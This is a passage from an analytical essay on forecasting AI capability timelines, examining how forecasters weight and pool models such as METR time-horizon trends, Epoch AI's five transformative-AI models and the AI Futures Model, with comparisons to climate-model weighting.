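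The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the three curves with a single number, the ratio between the difficulty of one doubling and the difficulty of the one before. Difficulty is the extra training computation needed, counting better algorithms as additional computation. Lifland's median for the ratio was 0.92. Forecasters using this version put a prior on the ratio instead of weights on curves, but the prior matters just as much. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one parameter could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, is an AI system that a company would rather keep than its human programmers.

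The new model moved the median date for full coding automation three to five years later. The AI Futures Project attributes more of that change to better modelling, mainly of how AI speeds up AI research, than to new evidence about AI.

### Three anchors that agree

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had just lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

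By August the AI Futures Project had become more doubtful, noting that no finite time horizon may correspond to an automated coder and that disagreement about faster growth led to vastly different dates. It added two other anchors, or ways to set the capability level at which coding becomes automatic. One is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

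For uplift, the forecaster assumes that the speed-up beyond 1, or u − 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The time needed is

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

which leads to about May 2028. The full model gives earlier dates because its doubling time shrinks as automation approaches.

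Each of the three forecasters chose weights for the anchors, and the model mixed the results. Uplift got the most weight because it is clearer what value corresponds to an automated coder, and because the trend looks closer to a plain exponential. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted its forecasting website as giving Kokotajlo's uplift anchor a weight of 49.9%. The quoted forecast for that anchor had a median of October 2027, with a 10% chance of arrival by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

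The weights mattered little, because all three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently", and became slightly more confident. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the anchors all feed the same model of computing power and research speed, and the same person guessed the parameters for each. The AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results first. Commenters particularly distrusted the revenue anchor, since revenue can rise with adoption and financing while capability stays the same.

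The inputs to each anchor are much more uncertain than the weights. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value today, based on a METR study, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Putting those into his formula gives 44 and 13 months respectively, a difference of about two and a half years from one input to the anchor that all three forecasters trust most.

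After the mixing, the forecasters made adjustments by hand. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. In effect, he gave a weight of 11–14% to a forecast in which an automated coder doesn't arrive before 2035. Kokotajlo compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario, judged that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace, and moved his date one month earlier. All these forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so the weights don't reflect the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

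### Eight people, five models

The effect of weights is clearer in an older exercise by Epoch AI, because its models gave different forecasts. Epoch reviewed forecasts of transformative or general AI, including judgement-based forecasts from 2021 to 2023, and asked eight staff members how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate. It then rescaled each person's answers to sum to one and averaged them across people.

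There were five models. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computation is needed to match the brain, or evolution, and when developers could afford it. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats past AI research as a series of failed trials and estimates how likely the next one is to succeed. An insights model extrapolates the rate of important discoveries. A whole brain emulation model forecasts when computers could simulate a human brain, and a phase-transitions model uses the timing of past jumps in economic growth.

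The table gives each model's probability of arrival by 2050, the average weights, and the weights of the two staff members who disagreed most. Epoch did not publish the last row, which is calculated from its table.

| Model | By 2050 | Average weight | Respondent 3 | Respondent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
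| Insights | 8% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Weighted average | | 29% | 41% | 16% |

Epoch's own combined figure is 27% rather than 29% because Epoch fitted a smooth curve to each model's probabilities before averaging. The spread between colleagues is far larger. Respondent 3's probability is two and a half times respondent 5's, although both read the same reports and shared an office culture of quantitative forecasting.

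Equal weights give a combined forecast of 20%. They put 60% of the weight on the outside view, because three of the five models extrapolate from broad historical rates instead of the details of AI progress. Averaging the models within each view first, and then averaging the two results, gives 22.5%. This requires a judgement about how to group the models, and Epoch's staff were split between weighting the two views equally and favouring the inside view.

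### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The figures above come from a linear pool, the weighted average of the models' probabilities. The alternative, the geometric mean of odds, converts each model's probability pᵢ to odds, multiplies the odds together with the weights wᵢ as exponents, and converts back:

o = o₁^w₁ × … × o_K^w_K, where oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and p = o/(1 + o)

Biological anchors gives odds of 0.47/0.53 = 0.89, and semi-informative priors gives odds of 0.12. With Epoch's average weights, the combined odds are 0.32, which is a probability of 24%, compared with 29% from the linear pool. These figures are again calculated from Epoch's table.

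Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool. Each model has its own assumptions, so the probability of AI by a date can be written as a sum over the models, where each term is the probability that a model's assumptions hold times the probability of AI by that date if they do. The weights stand in for the probabilities that the assumptions hold. For five forecasts by individuals and groups, including the forecasting website Metaculus, Epoch used the geometric mean of odds. Those forecasters had already taken everything they knew into account, and Epoch regarded this rule as best practice for combining such forecasts.

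The geometric rule suits this second use because its weights can stay the same when everyone learns something that multiplies their odds by the same factor. The combined odds then change by exactly that factor. In a linear pool of models, the weights have to change when evidence favours one model, because that model's assumptions become more probable. A forecaster who sets linear weights by judgement in 2023 and still uses them in 2026 has ignored three years of evidence about the models.

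The geometric rule is also sensitive to extreme forecasts. If the insights model, with its weight of 0.03, had given 0.001% instead of 8%, the linear pool would barely have changed, but the geometric result would have fallen from 24% to 20%. If the model had given exactly zero, the geometric result would have been zero. This rules out the geometric rule for a set of trend models that includes a curve with a ceiling, because such a curve can give zero probability to any level above the ceiling, and even a weight of 1% on it would then make the combined probability zero.

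Epoch's justification for the linear pool also has a weakness, because it is valid only if exactly one of the five models is right. Rescaling the weights to sum to one makes that assumption, but several models could be partly right, or all could be wrong. If the staff believed there was a 40% chance that none was right, the pool would account for only 60% of their forecast. The probability by 2050 could then be anywhere from 17% to 57%, depending on what they expected if all five were wrong.

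Epoch AI warned that its combined forecasts were sensitive to the weights and even more so to the pooling method. For the probability by 2050, however, the weights matter more, since changing the pooling rule moves the result by 5 percentage points and changing whose weights are used moves it by up to 25. Neither choice matters much when the forecasts are close together. For example, the five forecasts by people and groups ranged from 40% to 63% for 2050, and both rules give 57%.

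### What makes such a weight defensible

A reason for a weight should concern how the model works, and it should be possible to show that the reason is wrong. Epoch AI's staff gave whole brain emulation little weight partly because its projections of computing power had since failed, which anyone can check. They favoured Metaculus and Samotsvety, a team of successful competitive forecasters, largely because they knew and trusted both track records. Those records are reasonable evidence of general skill, but Epoch itself says it is unclear how accurate Metaculus is on long-range AI questions.

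The same evidence should also count only once. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of her own biological anchors model, and staff who gave the model a high weight tended to give her forecast a high weight too. Epoch avoided double counting by keeping the model and the forecast in separate pools. Merging the pools would count biological anchors twice, and again through some of the other forecasters who had read it.

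Forecasters should fix the weights before they see the answer. Lifland did this in his blind exercise on the difficulty of doublings, which was useful because the result went against his formula. Forecasters can then check whether a conclusion holds up under reasonable disagreement by publishing each person's weights, as Epoch did, or by letting readers change the parameters, as AI Futures does on its website. Epoch's 29% does not hold up well, but the August agreement between anchors does, at least with respect to the weights.

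It also helps to say in advance which result would change the weight, and when. Under the medians in *AI 2027*, the 80% time horizon should have been 82 minutes in February 2026 with constant growth and 95 minutes with faster growth. METR can't measure so small a difference, so the first year could not have shown whether 0.45 was sensible. By March 2027 the two curves reach 10 and 38 hours. If results scatter around either curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, a result of 38 hours would move even odds to about 6 to 1 in favour of faster growth, and 10 hours would do the reverse. A forecaster who wrote down 0.45 in April 2025 and keeps it whatever METR reports in 2027 would no longer be treating it as a probability.

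## Do weights learned from near forecasts hold for distant ones?

METR's results in 2027 may show whether constant or faster growth was the better forecast two years ahead. A forecaster interested in 2032 would still have to decide whether weights based on those results apply to longer lead times. Often they don't, because the errors of competing models grow at different rates as the lead time increases. The record of AI capability is too short to check whether they do in this case.

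### Why the best weights change with lead time

Suppose a forecaster extends two straight lines. One uses only the latest few AI models, so it starts close to the present frontier but has an uncertain slope. The other uses the whole record, so its slope is steadier but it starts further from the frontier. An error in the slope grows in proportion to the lead time, L years. The expected squared errors, in doublings, might be 0.2 + 1.0L² for the first line and 0.6 + 0.2L² for the second. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are these:

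| Lead time | Squared error, recent line | Squared error, long line | Best weight on the recent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 2 years | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 25.2 | 5.6 | 0.18 |

Even when learned perfectly, the weights from six-month forecasts give a squared error of 9.7 at five years, compared with 7.7 for equal weights and 4.6 for the best five-year weights. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the recent line would fall even further, from 0.68 at six months to about zero at five years. Wang and colleagues' general formula for optimal weights uses the variances and correlations of the errors at a single lead time, so each lead time has its own weights.

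Some pairs of models are an exception. If progress follows a quadratic, the straight line's bias and the quadratic model's extra estimation error grow in the same proportion as the forecast reaches further ahead, so the best weight is the same at every lead time. But this holds only if the true curve is exactly quadratic, which nobody can check from near forecasts.

### At most one five-year test

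METR's record runs from GPT-2, released in February 2019, to November 2026. That is seven years and nine months, which is too short for two non-overlapping five-year windows. Every five-year window in the record starts by November 2021 and ends no earlier than February 2024, so all of them share the 27 months between those dates.

Even the one available test is barely usable. Fitting a straight line takes at least two AI models, and the second in METR's series, GPT-3, came out in mid-2020, so the first possible five-year forecast was for mid-2025. Fitting a quadratic takes at least three, and the third, GPT-3.5, came out in 2022, so the first five-year quadratic forecast can't be checked until 2027. METR introduced the time horizon only in 2025, so nobody made these forecasts at the time, and anyone who reconstructs them now already knows what happened.

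### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

A mixture of forecasts is uncertain for two reasons. Each model is unsure of its own forecast, and the models disagree with each other. If model k has weight wₖ, mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, and μ̄ is the weighted average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ̄)²

The first sum is the average variance within the models and the second is the disagreement between them.

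The straight line and the quadratic in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* give mean dates for one-month tasks that are 10 months apart, with 95% intervals 14 and 19 months wide. If the distributions are roughly normal, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviations are 3.6 and 4.8 months. With equal weights, the average variance within the models is 18.1 square months and the disagreement between them adds (10/2)² = 25, or 58% of the total variance. For 125-year tasks, the mean dates are 31 months apart and the intervals are 28 and 44 months wide. The variance is then 88.5 within the models and 240 between them, so disagreement makes up 73% of the total.

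More data usually narrows each model's interval, but it reduces disagreement between the models only if it helps to tell them apart. So at the longer lead time, most of the uncertainty depends on the weights, which the record does little to determine. Moving 0.1 of the weight from the line to the quadratic makes the mean date for 125-year tasks 3.1 months earlier.

The exact shares depend on which curves the forecaster includes and on the correct width of the intervals, which the forecaster can only guess. Adding the power law with a third of the weight lowers the shares to 47% and 62%, because its dates are close to the quadratic's. The published intervals are too narrow. If they should be 1.5 times as wide, the shares for the two original curves fall to 38% and 55%.

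Disagreement between the models also gives the mixture two peaks for 125-year tasks, one near December 2029 and another near July 2032. The average date, in spring 2031, falls between them, where the probability density is only about a third of its value at the higher peak. Reporting only the average gives a date that is not especially likely under either model.

### A ceiling limits the final probability

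Including a saturating curve has a different effect. Suppose it has weight w, and gives AI a probability q of ever reaching some threshold, while the other models are certain that AI gets there eventually. However far ahead the forecast reaches, the mixture's probability can't exceed

1 − w(1 − q)

A weight of 0.2 on a curve that levels off below the threshold therefore caps the probability of ever reaching it at 80%. If the line and the quadratic share the other 0.8 equally, the median date for 125-year tasks moves only slightly, from about July 2031 to about February 2032. But the mixture no longer reaches 90% probability by any date. With more than half the weight on the saturating curve, it wouldn't have a median date either.

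Near forecasts provide almost no evidence about w, the weight on the saturating curve, because that curve scores about as well as the straight line until it nears its ceiling. If the ceiling is below the threshold, a forecaster who learned equal weights would have to give AI at most a 50% chance of ever reaching the threshold, simply because the two curves gave similar forecasts for the next six months. Making the ceiling uncertain can raise this cap. If 30% of the plausible ceilings are above the threshold, the cap for w = 0.2 rises from 80% to 86%. The forecaster then has to justify a distribution of ceilings, and the record can only rule out those that AI has already passed.

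### When the trend breaks

A structural break can make weights wrong even at the lead time where the forecaster learned them.

Suppose the time horizon doubles every eight months until a break and every four months afterwards. Before the break, one model forecasts that the eight-month pace will continue, and another forecasts the four-month pace. Each gives a normal forecast six months ahead with a standard deviation of 0.75 doublings. The first model leads by 0.5 points of log score per forecast before the break, so after four separate forecasts the product rule gives it 88% of the weight. The combined forecast of growth over the first year after the break is then 1.3 doublings too low, which makes the forecast time horizon too short by a factor of 2.5. With equal weights, the factor would be 1.7.

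Weights learned before 2024 would have failed in much the same way because, according to Epoch AI, progress changed when reasoning models arrived. But Korenblit's broken-line fit puts the change in early 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Either reasoning models explain only part of the change, or the fit dates it too early.

Discarding everything from before a break looks like the obvious response. But Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that it can be better to keep some of the earlier data. Old data biases the estimate but also makes it less noisy. Suppose a forecaster wants a model's average score after a break, and has n scores from after it and m from before. The scores have variance s², and the break changed their average by Δ. Averaging all of them gives an expected squared error of

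(mΔ/(m + n))² + s²/(m + n)

and using only the recent ones gives s²/n. All the old scores together are worth keeping when Δ is smaller than s√(1/n + 1/m). The table shows the squared error with four scores after the break, for s = 1.

| Size of the break | Last 4 scores | Last 8 scores | Last 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
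| 2 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.86 |

Keeping old scores improves the result by at most 0.14 when the break is small and worsens it by up to 1.6 when the break is large. The forecaster would estimate the size of the break from the same scores, with a standard error of about 0.6, so the case in the first row would be hard to tell from the one in the third. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* reports that, for models that predict each value from earlier ones, the best amount of data to use depends on the direction of the break as well as its size.

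Discounting old errors gradually avoids having to choose a cutoff date. If each score counts λ times as much as the one after it, a long record is equivalent to (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) equally weighted scores, and a share λ⁴ of the weight falls on scores from before the last four. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the equivalent number of scores from three to nine, but it also increases the older scores' share of the weight from 6% to 41%. A forecaster can also treat the slope and the scatter differently. The slope from before 2024 is a poor guide to the slope now, but the scatter of AI models around the trend may not have changed, so older AI models could still help to estimate it.

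### Errors that every model shares

Combining models protects against some breaks. Wang and colleagues note that models differ in how quickly they adapt to instability, so a change that makes one forecast badly wrong may have little effect on another. If developers slow their spending on computation, for example, the time horizon might double 1.5 times in a year when the trend models forecast three doublings. A compute-scaling model would be about right if the forecaster foresaw the slowdown and entered a lower figure for computation. Averaging the two forecasts would then roughly halve the trend models' error.

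Suppose that developers find a better way to train AI, and the time horizon doubles 4.5 times. Neither the date nor the amount of computation predicts this improvement, so both types of model forecast three doublings, which is 1.5 too few, and so does every weighted average of the two.

Averaging more models does not reduce the error they share. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, averaging a hundred models still leaves about half of that variance.

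Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that AI forecasts have repeatedly missed changes of this kind. Economists in 2013 expected computers to handle only tasks that a programmer could specify in detail, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming, mathematics and image generation, which Erdil counts among the main capabilities of 2025. Erdil chose these cases to support his argument, and he grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do to some degree. METR's time horizon mostly covers such tasks, so his argument applies less to forecasts of the time horizon itself than to forecasts that treat it as a measure of everything AI will be able to do.

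### How climate scientists weight projections they cannot test

Climate scientists also combine models to make forecasts decades before anyone can check them, and they have directly compared near and distant forecasts. They can test seasonal forecasts with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past seasons made as if in advance. *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* (Weigel) reports a test on summer temperatures from 1960 to 2001, using one forecasting system from the European weather centre and one from Britain's Met Office. Combining the two with equal weights beat either system alone. Weights learned from 40 years of hindcasts did better still, but weights learned from fewer than 20 years did worse than equal weights.

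That threshold is for one pair of climate models and may not apply elsewhere. If it applied to AI, a forecaster would need ten years of separate six-month forecasts, or a century of separate five-year ones.

Even with ample data, the best model of today's climate may not be the best model of a warmer one, because approximations that work now could fail and processes that are small now, such as carbon-cycle feedbacks, could become important. *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* (Weigel, Knutti and colleagues, 2010) cites several studies that found only a weak relation between how well models match the present climate and what they project. In the paper's simple simulated climate, wrong weights could harm projections more than the best weights would help, especially when natural variability was high. The paper concludes that equal weights may be the better and more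 transparent choice for many applications.

Seven years later, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, argued that for some questions it makes no sense to treat all models equally. Their example was Arctic sea ice in September. Some models have almost no ice today, and others have more ice in 2100 than satellites observe now. They gave model i a weight proportional to

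e^(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ e^(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)), summing over the other models j

where Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations and Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model j. A model that is far from the observations gets almost no weight, and two identical models share the weight that one would get. The researchers measured distance by the amount of September ice, its trend, and the average and variability of monthly temperatures. For moderate emissions, the weighted models projected an almost ice-free September by 2100, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to support any conclusion.

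The result depends on σ_D, which controls how much the formula reduces a model's weight for a poor match. With only one real climate, Knutti and colleagues couldn't estimate σ_D from past projections, so they ran a perfect-model test. They treated each climate model in turn as the truth, weighted the others by how well they matched its "present", and checked whether the weighted range contained its future. For about 90% of the ranges to do so, as intended, σ_D had to be at least 0.37, or 0.57 if each institution contributed only one model. A model at distance 0.74 gets a twentieth of the weight of a model at 0.37 under the first value, but more than a quarter of it under the second. Smaller values of σ_D gave better central forecasts but ranges that were too narrow, so choosing σ_D by central forecasts alone would have led to overconfidence.

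The two papers share an author and disagree less than they seem to. Knutti and colleagues recommend equal weights when nobody knows which observations matter for a projection, and ask researchers to publish unweighted results alongside weighted ones. They also argue that weights based on irrelevant observations do little harm unless there are few models, and forecasters of AI capability usually have about five. The sea ice weights also rest on a physical mechanism, since a stronger feedback between ice and sunlight speeds up both past and future melting. No equally well-understood mechanism links how well a curve fits METR's results from 2025 with how well it will forecast 2032.

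Parts of the method could still help AI forecasters. A forecaster could run a perfect-model test by simulating records from each curve in turn, learning weights from the part up to 2026, and checking the five-year forecasts. This would show whether a weighting method is overconfident without waiting until 2031, though it can't test a future that none of the curves describes. The penalty for similar models needs more care. All the AI curves look like duplicates when compared on past data, because they fit the same points. The forecaster would have to compare their forecasts at the lead time in question, and at five years the line and the quadratic are far apart.

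### Allowing for what the models leave out

One remedy is to add a model of breaks themselves. Suppose breaks arrive at random, at a constant rate, and each changes the pace of progress by an amount with a standard deviation of one doubling a year. If METR's record contains one break in seven years and nine months, the simplest estimate of the rate is 0.13 a year. The uncertainty that breaks add to a forecast then grows with the cube of the lead time:

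variance = 0.13 × L³/3

| Lead time | Chance of at least one break | Standard deviation added |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 0.07 doublings |
| 1 year | 12% | 0.2 doublings |
| 2 years | 23% | 0.6 doublings |
| 5 years | 48% | 2.3 doublings |

We can't tell from six-month scores whether a forecaster has allowed for breaks, because breaks hardly affect those scores. In five-year forecasts, the same breaks make the time horizon uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. The rate of breaks is little more than a guess because the record contains only one, and a 95% interval for the chance of a break within five years runs from 2% to 97%.

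Erdil's own forecast comes from a different kind of added model, which doesn't extrapolate capability scores. He assumes that the computation needed to discover brain-like learning algorithms could be anything up to 10⁴⁵ operations, with each factor of ten equally likely. If developers have used 10³⁰ so far and use a thousand times more by 2030, they cover 3 of the remaining 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for the chance that his model is wrong, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher. The model's errors have little to do with METR's tasks, which makes it useful in a combination. But its result depends mostly on the assumption of equal likelihood, and it forecasts human-level AI instead of a time horizon, so a forecaster would have to convert one into the other before pooling them.

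A simpler remedy is to widen the forecasts. Weigel attributes much of the success of combining climate models to widening, because a mixture of overconfident models spreads its probability more widely than any one of them. He reports that when the models' errors are highly correlated, widening a single model often works as well as combining several, or better. The log score penalises forecasts that are too narrow more than those that are too wide. Stating a standard deviation twice the true one lowers the score by 0.32 points per forecast on average, while stating half the true one lowers it by 0.81. But a correction learned from six-month forecasts is too small for five-year ones, so the forecaster has to choose most of the extra width by judgement.

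Forecasters can also register dated forecasts in advance. A useful entry would give each model's full distribution at several lead times, the weights, and the rules for scoring lower bounds and changes to METR's tasks. Knutti and colleagues explain that tests reconstructed from past data are a poor substitute in climate science because researchers have already used the recent data to build and check their models. The same is true of anyone who chooses AI curves today.

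A test of the straight line against the quadratic on one-month tasks could give a clear result fairly soon. Taking the published intervals at face value, the odds shift towards the quadratic by a factor of about 200 if AI reaches the one-month threshold by November 2027, and towards the straight line by a factor of about 25 if it hasn't done so by September 2028. If the intervals are 50% wider, those factors fall to about 16 and 6. METR would need enough tasks of that length to measure the threshold, and either result would test the curves only one or two years ahead. Someone who registers a five-year forecast every November from 2026 will have six results by November 2036, but only two of them will come from periods that don't overlap.
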